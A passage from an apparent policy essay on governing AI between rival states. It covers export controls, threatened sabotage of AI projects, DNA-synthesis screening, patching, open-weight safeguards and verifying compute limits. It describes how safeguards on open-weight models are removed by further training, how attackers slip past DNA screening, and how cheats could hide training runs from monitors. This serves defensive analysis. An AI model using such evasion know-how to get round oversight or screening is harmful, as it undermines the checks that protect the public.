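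An American company can block suspicious accounts and limit how many answers a customer can collect. It can't completely prevent distillation (training another model on its model's answers) while it sells access, because answers collected for training look much like an ordinary customer's. Holding back its strongest models would protect them better, but the company would lose sales.

The US and China are extending export controls beyond hardware. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare. In October, China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' access to them through websites and apps. It exempts technology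 that is already public. These rules may slow the transfer of know-how, but they will do little to restrict models that anyone can already download.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by a mainly Chinese group of experts, concludes that technology controls "have not effectively restricted the proliferation of AI" and may weaken the countries that impose them. The report is right about proliferation, but that doesn't prove the controls failed. Without them, Chinese companies might have trained stronger models and run far more copies. Nobody can observe that alternative, so estimates of how many months the controls have gained for the countries that impose them are uncertain.

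Denial probably does more to limit how much AI a rival can run than to stop it from building a model close to the best. That limit still matters in a war, where ten thousand copies of a good hacking model could do more than a hundred copies of a slightly better one. Denial does less for safety, because a lead reduces the risk of an accident only if the leader uses the extra time for precautions.

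Denying technology to rivals can also increase enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety in Armstrong's model is 0.4. If export controls raise the lead to 0.3 but also raise enmity to 0.75, the leader is further ahead, but its safety is still 0.4.

### Threatening sabotage

A state that can neither reach an agreement nor stay ahead may threaten to sabotage its rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect states to feel threatened by a rival's bid for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, because the rival could either dominate everyone else or lose control of its AI and harm everyone. They therefore expect other states to sabotage any such project, and the prospect of sabotage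 to deter states from attempting one.

The sabotage could begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and escalate to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that sabotage is relatively easy and that this form of deterrence already describes the AI superpowers' position. The claim about deterrence is hard to test because the absence of known attacks could mean that deterrence works, that nobody has yet made a serious bid for dominance, or that governments aren't willing to attack.

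Suppose state B thinks that state A's project has a 20% chance of giving A dominance, which would be a loss of 100 units for B. Sabotage would halve that chance, reducing B's expected loss from 20 to 10. If a missile strike has a 10% chance of starting a war in which B loses 300, it adds an expected loss of 30, so B won't strike unless it thinks A's chance of dominance is above 60%. A cyberattack with a 10% chance of retaliation that does 30 units of damage adds an expected loss of only 3, so B would try that. The threat of a cyberattack is therefore easier to believe, but A can defend against it more easily, by improving its security and keeping copies of its work.

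B also has to detect the project. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to design a more powerful AI. Hendrycks and colleagues propose espionage and greater transparency about data centres. Spies might provide enough evidence to justify a cyberattack, but B would want much better evidence before firing a missile.

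Red lines are difficult to set because AI usually improves gradually. State B could threaten to attack any project in state A that lets AI improve itself without human control, but companies already use AI for part of their research, and it isn't obvious how much more would cross the line. Drawing the line too early would threaten ordinary commercial research, but if B waits too long, A may already have copied the finished model to a dozen places, and sabotage will achieve little. This gives B a reason to attack early on weak evidence, much as a state with vulnerable missiles has a reason to launch them on warning of an attack.

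Any attack could escalate, because the target might not know whether the attacker meant to spoil one training run or to start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states tell each other in advance how they would escalate, and build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. They admit that setting thresholds, signalling intent and watching rival projects are "wicked problems", which have no purely technical solution.

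Historical evidence for the threat of preventive attack is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. These cases show that people consider preventive attacks when a rival is about to gain a powerful weapon. But the United States carried out neither attack, and both rivals built their arsenals.

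A state can threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project on its own, but it needs the rival's cooperation to make the threat stable, because stability depends on transparency about data centres and a shared understanding of red lines. Two governments that could arrange these might also be able to agree to slow down. The threat could still help such an agreement last, since a state has less to gain by cheating if it expects others to sabotage its project.

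### Safety research that rivals can share

Rivals can cooperate on safety without agreeing on limits. As with the locks on nuclear weapons, a leading state may gain by giving a safeguard away. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine when this is wise. They identify four dangers:

- The research may make AI more capable everywhere.
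- It may help the rival more than the state that shares it.
- It may reveal secrets.
- It may give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in software that both sides use.

In one common safety method, developers ask people to rate a model's answers, then train the model to give the kind of answers the raters prefer. This makes the model less likely to produce harmful answers, but it also makes it more useful, so a state that shares an improved version of the method may speed up its rival's AI development. Sharing tests of whether a model can help build a biological or nuclear weapon has a different drawback, because a good test relies on experts' knowledge of which steps are hardest, and they would not want to reveal that to a rival.

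Bucknall and colleagues conclude that research on verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for cooperation between rival states. Rivals have a practical reason to develop verification methods together, because neither side will trust a method that only the other understands. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists worked together in the Joint Verification Experiment on methods for verifying limits on nuclear weapons.

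American and Chinese researchers have kept working together despite political tensions. In 2017, China overtook Britain as Americans' most frequent research collaborator, and it still was when Bucknall and colleagues wrote. Most American papers on AI safety, however, had no foreign co-author. Governments could build on these contacts by letting scientists from both countries try to cheat a verification method on a small, harmless model. Both sides would learn how well the method works without opening their frontier laboratories to each other.

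## Attacks by criminals and terrorists who use AI

Rival governments can bargain over AI because each has something to offer and something to lose. Ransomware gangs and terrorist cells won't negotiate, so governments have to prevent their attacks or limit the damage. Governments can try to keep attackers from getting what they need, such as the genetic material for a biological weapon or an AI model that can break into networks. This fails if one country lets attackers buy or download what the others withhold. Each government can also defend its own country without anyone else's consent, through vaccines, well-prepared hospitals and secure networks.

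### How much AI helps an attacker

AI clearly helps criminals break into computer networks. The evidence that it helps with biological weapons is more mixed, because an attacker needs materials and practical skill as well as information.

The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned in October 2026 that AI could change the biological weapons threat. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) also reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which found that models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a genetic design task from start to finish.

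*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a study in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks in the summer of 2025. About half had access to AI models, and the rest had only the internet. Roughly 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks.

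The trial is somewhat reassuring about the models of mid-2025. But only about nine people finished the core tasks, too few to rule out a modest benefit from AI, and models have improved a great deal since. The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have some training, whom AI may help more. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies have added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models would help novices make such weapons.

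A government can act before it settles this question, because checks on who buys dangerous genetic material can stop attackers whether they learned biology at university or from a chatbot.

### What happens to an order for synthetic DNA

A researcher can type a genetic sequence into a supplier's website and receive the DNA by post. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) treats this step, where a digital sequence becomes physical material, as the main point for intercepting misuse.

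CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* outlines a new American policy for DNA suppliers. A supplier that follows it checks who each customer is and sends the ordered sequence to a screener, which compares it with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the screener finds a match, it reports the order to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier has to find out whether the customer has a legitimate reason for the order, as a vaccine laboratory may well have. The supplier reports any concern it can't resolve and keeps its records for at least eight years so that investigators can trace who bought what.

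Suppliers' checks on sequences and on customers each cover a weakness in the other. A supplier that checked only sequences would have to turn away vaccine researchers or trust everyone who claimed to be one, while checking only customers would miss a dishonest employee of a respectable institute.

The checks can fail even at suppliers that have promised to make them. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which researchers posed as a fictitious organisation with no laboratory. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped them genetic material from a dangerous virus. The 36 included 12 of the 13 tested suppliers that belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members promise to screen. A rule that only requires suppliers to declare that they screen would therefore give little protection.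 AI may also help people to design dangerous sequences that screening based on existing lists would miss, so governments need to keep testing suppliers' screening.

### Why most suppliers are not enough

Only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify, according to Zakaria and colleagues. Others may screen without advertising it. Even if most of them do, an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, as Trager pointed out in 2022.

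Suppose there are 100 suppliers. Those that screen orders stop 95% of dangerous ones, and the others stop none. If 90 suppliers screen and an attacker picks one of the 100 at random, his order has a 14.5% chance of getting through (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05). The table shows how the attacker's overall chance of success depends on what he knows and how a refusal affects him.

| The attacker's situation | 50 of 100 suppliers screen | 90 of 100 suppliers screen |
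|---|---|---|
| Knows which suppliers don't screen | 100% | 100% |
| Picks at random, can try five times, and nobody reports a refusal | 98% | 54% |
| Picks at random and can keep trying, but half of all refusals lead to his arrest | 69% | 25% |
| Picks at random, and every refusal leads to his arrest | 52.5% | 14.5% |

Persuading another 40 suppliers to screen makes no difference if the attacker already knows one that doesn't. But if he has to guess, and each refusal may bring the police, screening by those 40 cuts his chance of success by nearly two-thirds or more. Reporting refused orders therefore matters about as much as the number of suppliers that screen. Reporting is also weak across borders, because an attacker refused by a German supplier can try one in another country that may never hear of the refusal. Mehta and Hopkins note that mistrust between the United States and China can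 hinder the sharing of information about suspicious customers.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026), written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, sets two aims for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen, and an attacker shouldn't be able to tell easily which ones might let an order through. The second aim is in tension with the American policy, under which the government will publish a list of approved suppliers. Honest laboratories need the list to know where they may buy, but an attacker can read it too, and will start with the companies missing from it. The list does less harm if many unlisted suppliers also screen.

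DNA suppliers have a commercial reason not to screen orders. A supplier that skips the checks can charge less, deliver sooner, and may attract customers whom others turn away. A supplier that screens pays the full cost, but everyone an epidemic might reach benefits. Governments face a milder version of the same problem. A country that requires its suppliers to screen gains some protection against local attackers, but it remains exposed to diseases made with DNA from elsewhere.

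### The rules in late 2026

The United States issued a policy on screening synthetic DNA orders on 5 November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. An institution that breaks the rule can lose its funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, will verify the screeners and test them with mock orders. Laboratories can also print DNA themselves on benchtop machines, and new machines will have to block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised.

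The policy's main gap is that it doesn't bind privately funded buyers, who carry out an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who says that the rules for benchtop machines leave out those already in use and that DNA synthesis isn't the only route to a dangerous pathogen. 王 also quotes Drew Endy of Stanford, who doubts that NIST will get enough money for all its new work.

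Congress is considering two bills that would cover private buyers too, and their support is unusual for a regulation. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in signing FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies have an interest in placing the check at the DNA supplier instead of in their own products, but the supplier is a good place for it because the check works whichever AI model an attacker has used.

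The European Commission proposed a broader law, the Biotech Act, in December 2025, partly because some member states have no screening rules and others' rules differ. Mehta and Hopkins report that it would apply to every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue, and they expect it to be adopted in 2027. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* notes that the law would also cover benchtop machines and set up a group to watch for new risks, including those from AI models in biology.

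Britain relies on voluntary guidance, DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024). Ministers have considered making screening a legal duty, according to unnamed sources cited in The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

China had no national screening policy as of October 2026, according to Mehta and Hopkins, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the industry consortium and say they screen. Zhang estimated in *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology* (2025) that the Chinese market was worth 0.9 billion yuan in 2023, about 13% of the world total. Wang, Sun and Zhang of Tianjin University urged China in *基因合成筛查的机制及应用* (2025) to build its own screening system quickly.

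A country that buys a lot of synthetic DNA can get foreign suppliers to screen orders without a treaty. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA. They think American rules could reduce the risk from about half of all orders, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep those customers. But a supplier could screen only its American orders, and suppliers that sell only in their own regions have no American customers to lose.

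Those suppliers may need help more than pressure. Researchers interviewed scientists in 15 African countries, and most said the companies they bought from did little or no screening, largely because few of these countries have clear rules. Zakaria and colleagues want governments to begin with cheap screening tools and short checklists, and to tighten standards later. They fear that small suppliers will give up if they must meet the latest American standard from the start. This gradual approach seems right for an attacker who picks a supplier at random, since even a basic check raises his chance of arrest.

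Diplomats can also discuss screening under the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) argues that screening fits the treaty because it controls access to dangerous material without hampering peaceful research, and it asks member states to say so explicitly. Christine Wormuth of NTI wants biosecurity to be a priority in the AI talks between the United States and China. It should be one of the easier items to agree on, because neither government benefits when a terrorist buys a pathogen.

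### Finding a flaw and installing the fix

Finding and repairing a flaw in widely used software is a best-effort problem, but the repair protects only the computers on which someone installs it.

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before website owners installed the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Within five days attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media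 UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass attacks.

A few researchers and volunteer developers produced the repair that everyone needed, without any government having to negotiate for it. After that, a very large number of website owners in every country had to install it. If 10 million sites were affected and owners repaired 95% of them within a week, half a million would still be open to attack. Publishing a repair can even make the unrepaired sites less safe for a while, because attackers can study it to learn what the flaw was.

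Installing software fixes is still easier for one state to manage alone than screening DNA. A ministry that fixes its own website removes most of the danger to it, even if foreign ministries don't fix theirs. Some danger remains, because criminals can use a hijacked server in one country to attack people in another, and a hospital may depend on a foreign company that is slow to update its software. But a government can remove much of this danger by setting deadlines for installing fixes, both for its own agencies and for the companies that run its power grid, banks and hospitals.

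The early leak exposed a weakness that is harder for one state to fix alone. People who find a serious flaw usually keep it secret until a repair is ready, and they may need to warn companies in several countries. If 50 people know and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 39%.

A flaw is much easier to deal with if it is found before anyone depends on the product. HAWK was a proposed American standard for digital signatures, which prove that a message or software update comes from the claimed sender. It was designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Halving a strength of 128 bits divides the work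 of breaking a scheme by about 18 billion billion.

The search took 60 hours, and the designers of HAWK withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Nobody had deployed it, so there were no systems to repair. The search cost about 100,000 dollars in usage, so a single government could afford to have AI examine every candidate standard, and all other countries would benefit.

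### Who should know about broken cryptography

A weakness in cryptography that people already use is much harder to deal with. Banks, armies and phone makers may need years to replace the vulnerable cryptography, and until they do, anyone who learns of the attack can use it.

In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Digg summarised the report in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses that, in their view, pose no immediate threat to the public. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), of 5 December, did not announce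 a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). She argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Secrecy gives defenders time to replace a vulnerable system, but only until someone else finds the same weakness. If the chance of that is 3% each month, the chance that someone finds it before the replacement is finished is about 52% for a replacement that takes two years and about 17% for one that takes six months.

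Restricting a finding is justified only while engineers are using the time to replace what is broken. A pause on research doesn't help them, and may leave them unaware of a second weakness in the replacement. Because the NSA intercepts foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, its role might lead a foreign government to suspect it of keeping a weakness secret in order to use it. Telling the people who maintain the affected software, including those abroad, would reduce some of that suspicion, though each extra person told makes a leak more likely.

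### Safeguards stop where open weights begin

A company that runs a model on its own computers can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and it can also watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. A government can require these safeguards from every company on its territory. They do not restrict an attacker who can download a comparable model and run it on his own machines.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains why safeguards built into an open-weight model offer little protection. The developer can't recall the model once it is published, and users can remove its safeguards with a little further training, at low cost. Some users weaken the safeguards by accident while adapting the model for legitimate work. Licences that forbid harmful uses are hard to enforce. There is also no common standard for deciding which models are too dangerous to publish,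 so one company may release a model that another would hold back.

The best open-weight models are only some months behind the leading models, so safeguards on the leading models delay attackers by about that long. The delay is useful if defenders act during it. For example, a software company can use the strongest hosted model to find flaws in its own products before a similar model becomes available to everyone. If it waits, criminals will be searching for the same flaws at the same time.

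Before releasing its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese developer Moonshot tried to make it safer by removing material on cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The change doubled the share of tasks the model failed, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over the previous model, which had scored 33%. Much of the remaining skill probably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot could hardly remove without ruining the product.

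Leaving hacking material out of a model's training should protect against misuse for longer than training the model to refuse, because an attacker has to teach the model the missing material instead of just removing the refusals. Attackers can still do this, since plenty of writing about hacking is public. The omission also seems to have put Moonshot at little disadvantage, since Kimi K3.1 Pro still outranked other open-weight models, so it is reasonable to ask other developers to do the same. But it protects people only until someone publishes an equally capable model trained on the material, and neither the United States nor China can prevent that everywhere.

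### Defending at home

The case for relying mainly on domestic resilience is that it helps even when nobody knows who the attacker is or where he got his tools. A hospital with spare beds and tested backups copes better with a natural epidemic, a laboratory accident, a terrorist attack or ransomware. Gronvall accepts that DNA screening is necessary, but she wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Trager likewise treats screening as only the first layer of defence, followed by testing populations for new pathogens, quarantine and medical care.

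Governments have begun to pay for some of this. In October 2026, Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to strengthen the country's defences against biological threats. The lab has up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Such spending easily passes the incentive test for a rich country, which would want better vaccines even if terrorists did not use AI.

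Some attacks could spread faster than defenders can respond. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. If cases of a disease double every four days, one infection becomes about 34 million in that time, and the vaccine would arrive after most of the damage. An automated attack on software may spread even faster, reaching every vulnerable server within hours, while a small business may take weeks to install a fix.

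This reply is correct about the most contagious diseases, but it doesn't defeat the case for resilience. If early testing and quarantine slowed the doubling time to 20 days, one infection would become only 32 in the same 100 days. A country can build much of the capacity for that on its own. But if the first cases are abroad, how quickly it can respond depends on how soon a foreign doctor notices them and whether that doctor's government reports them. A well-defended state can keep its losses from most cybercrime tolerable while other states do little, but against a contagious weapon it also needs DNA suppliers to screen orders and its neighbours to report outbreaks.

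## What can be verified, and at what cost

To test whether DNA suppliers screen their orders, researchers placed orders themselves. Governments can seldom test a rival's promise so easily, and many problems that require mutual restraint can't be solved without such a test. A state that keeps an agreement while its rival secretly breaks it may end up worse off than if it had never agreed.

The more a state can gain by cheating, the better the evidence has to be. Suppose states A and B have agreed to run trials on their uncrewed boats, and A would save 2 units by skipping them for a year. If B finds out, it ends the deal for five years, and A loses 2 units a year, or 10 in all. A then gains by cheating only if B has less than a 20% chance of catching it. If both states also care about their relative power, A's gain from cheating rises to 8 units, and B needs an 80% chance of catching A to deter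 it.

The evidence also has to arrive in time. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that inspectors provide information but no warning if they discover a forbidden training run after the developer has finished and copied the model.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Rivals rarely agree to limit their weapons, although limits could save both a great deal of money. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of secret cheating can't fully explain this, because a state could prove its compliance by letting in inspectors, who cost very little compared with an arms race. The obstacle is that inspectors might also see things the state wants to keep secret.

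In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm and the other monitors it. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learns by attacking or arming itself. Suppose inspectors must visit eight of an army's ten bases to have an 80% chance of finding a hidden missile. If the army thinks a rival who knew the layout of five bases could defeat it, no number of visits will satisfy both sides. A detector at each gate might satisfy both, because the inspectors wouldn't have to go inside.

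Weapons inspections in Iraq show how badly verification can fail. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and his security service's offices. Inspectors had good reason to visit the palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. But Saddam also had reason to keep them out, because he lived there, the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed spies in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

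Between the world wars, Britain accepted battleship limits, which needed no inspections. It resisted inspections of its army and air force because they would have exposed its shortage of supplies, which a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

The United States and the Soviet Union limited what inspectors could learn under their 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own factories. The treaty instead relied on narrower checks. At one production plant, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Fujimoto and Benz describe another device, which measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside.

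Earlier scholars put more of the blame for failed negotiations on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that politicians can block a deal mainly because the trade-off is severe, with one side's hawks demanding inspections the other side can't safely accept. Their explanation is plausible for the cases they chose, but it probably understates how often a government expects to win the race.

### When military and civilian uses look alike

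Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examined 24 weapons technologies to see which ones states had managed to limit. They found that it matters how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones and how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology. When the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, and if the technology is also widely used, a close look reveals many unrelated secrets.

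| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: states have several ways to check limits | Warships, tanks and aircraft: states can count them and restrict where inspectors go |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Nuclear material: inspections are intrusive but reveal little about other forces | Drones, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons: states have agreed on almost nothing |

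Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone", and they expect military AI to fall into it. A rival would have to see an AI system's code to tell what the system is for, and a state won't share the code because the rival could also learn from it how other weapons or products work.

The argument is convincing for AI inside a weapon, but less so for training large models. Daley places training clusters between missile silos and biotechnology. They need buildings, electricity and cooling that outsiders can see, but one cluster may serve both a chatbot company and an intelligence agency. A limit on the size of training runs also avoids part of this difficulty, because it can apply to every large run, whatever its purpose.

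### Vehicles, software and conduct in a crisis

Vehicles are the easiest of these to verify. A 1990 treaty limited the numbers of tanks, combat aircraft and other conventional weapons in Europe, and its members inspected one another under restrictions on time and place. Governments could count large uncrewed warships in much the same way, but a count doesn't show how autonomous each ship is.

To verify human control, inspectors would have to examine software, which can change as soon as they leave. If they find that a drone can't attack without an operator's approval, they can record a digital fingerprint of its program, a short code that would be different if anyone had altered it. This proves what the drone contained that day, but a technician could load another version the next morning and restore the approved one before the next visit. Occasional inspections, which were enough for battleships,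 are therefore not enough for software.

Fujimoto and Benz note that arms inspectors have relied on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. They find no equivalent for predicting whether an AI system will do harm. Researchers can partly work out what happens inside a neural network, but not well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

A physical switch would be easier to inspect than a program. If a ship's gun can't fire until an officer closes a switch that no software can operate, inspectors can trace the wiring. This might suit large guns and nuclear launchers, but not cheap drones, because an army could build thousands more without the switch. A switch also wouldn't prove that the officer had thought about the decision. Sealed records of when each alarm sounded and when the officer approved a response would be better evidence. But an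 enemy could use them to learn exactly how fast the ship reacts, so the navy would probably refuse to share them.

When a state breaks a promise about conduct in a crisis, the other side can collect the evidence for itself. If state A's boat enters a forbidden zone or aims its radar at state B's boat, B's sensors will pick it up. Vaynman and Volpe therefore suggest rules about behaviour where states can't verify limits on the technology. But a state discovers a violation only after the damage is done, which may be tolerable for a collision but not for a nuclear launch. B also can't tell just from detecting a shot whether an officer or a program fired it. This would make the American and Chinese understanding that people should be involved in military decisions hard to verify.

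### Evidence about large training runs

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares draft agreements that would prohibit AI training runs using more than a set number of arithmetic operations, from 10^24 to 10^27 depending on the draft. Inspectors would have to check that known data centres do only what their owners declare and that nobody has hidden others.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on published research and 18 expert interviews to identify six layers of evidence: records made by the chips, taps on the cables between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, but they want several so that a cheat would have to defeat them all.

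Inspectors could start by accounting for chips. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, and three companies make the memory they need, so governments could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre. Older chips are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, and they expect about a million to remain unaccounted for after further work. About 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could complete a run of 10^27 operations in two years, so the missing million could complete 50 such runs in that time if they are about as powerful.

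Inspectors could also visit data centres and count the chips, provided they knew where the data centres were. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) says such visits could begin immediately if states allowed them.

Satellites can find the largest data centres. One with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place beside such a small building. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Smaller sites are harder to spot because the cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks much like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. An owner who actively conceals a site might hide even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

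A developer could also split a run among many small sites that exchange results over the internet. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) considers sites with 16 H100 chips. Each site uses as much electricity as about 20 American households, and a run of 10^26 operations would need about 130 such sites for two years. A site with its own electricity meter would stand out because it uses so much power day and night, so a careful developer evading detection would hide it inside a larger business.

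About 235,000 American locations are large enough to hide one of the cheat's 130 sites. If inspectors visited about 2,650 of these locations a year at random, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden site within two years. So few visits are enough because the cheat has to keep every site hidden. After two years, inspectors would have visited about 2.3% of the locations, so each hidden site would have a 97.7% chance of escaping detection, but the chance that all 130 escaped would be 0.977^130, or about 5%. Inspectors would also have a roughly even chance of finding one in the first six months, while most of the training was still to come.

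In Parshall's worst case, inspectors would need to make about 6,700 visits a year. If each visit cost $10,000, the total would be $67 million, which a large government could easily afford. The US workplace safety agency already makes about 30,000 inspections a year. Smaller runs are harder to catch. A run of 10^25 operations needs only 13 sites, and finding one would take about 24,000 visits a year, or 40,000 in the worst case.

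Power companies have already found hidden sites of this size. Cannabis growers in British Columbia once stole electricity at, by Parshall's estimate, 4,000 sites, each using about as much power as 16 AI chips. The power company compared the electricity entering each area with the amount recorded on customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. But Parshall's method depends on accurate data from the grid and misses sites that generate their own power. It would help a government police its own companies, but a rival government could falsify the data to hide its own project.

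A power meter can also help inspectors detect AI training at a known data centre. During training, thousands of chips calculate together, exchange results and start again about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a program that looks for this rhythm in simulated data. It detected at least 96% of training runs that nobody had tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

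They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle had much effect, and in small-scale training it took 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result. A day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of those runs. These are good results for such a simple instrument, but the method still needs a trial in a real data centre, where other work with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms.

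Chips could record which programs they run, but inspectors would have to trust whoever designed and made the chips, and owners might have to replace older ones. Cable taps could work with existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record a cluster's traffic so that inspectors could check it against what the owner has declared. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work on a small cluster that both sides guard. None of these methods would reveal a site the inspectors didn't know about.

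People may reveal what instruments miss. Wasil and colleagues recount that defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, and that in 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work. Suppose 200 people know about a network of hidden AI sites. If each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If fear of punishment lowers each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report falls to 18%. Whistleblower programmes are cheap and quick to set up, but they probably work worst in the states that most need watching.

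The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, and could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues warn that cheats will probably be able to evade chip records, cable taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress.

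A limit on compute will also need regular revision, because better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. Governments could try to restrict research on those algorithms, but research by a few people leaves much less evidence than a data centre does. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms that might help, ranked by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits.

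### False alarms and follow-up inspections

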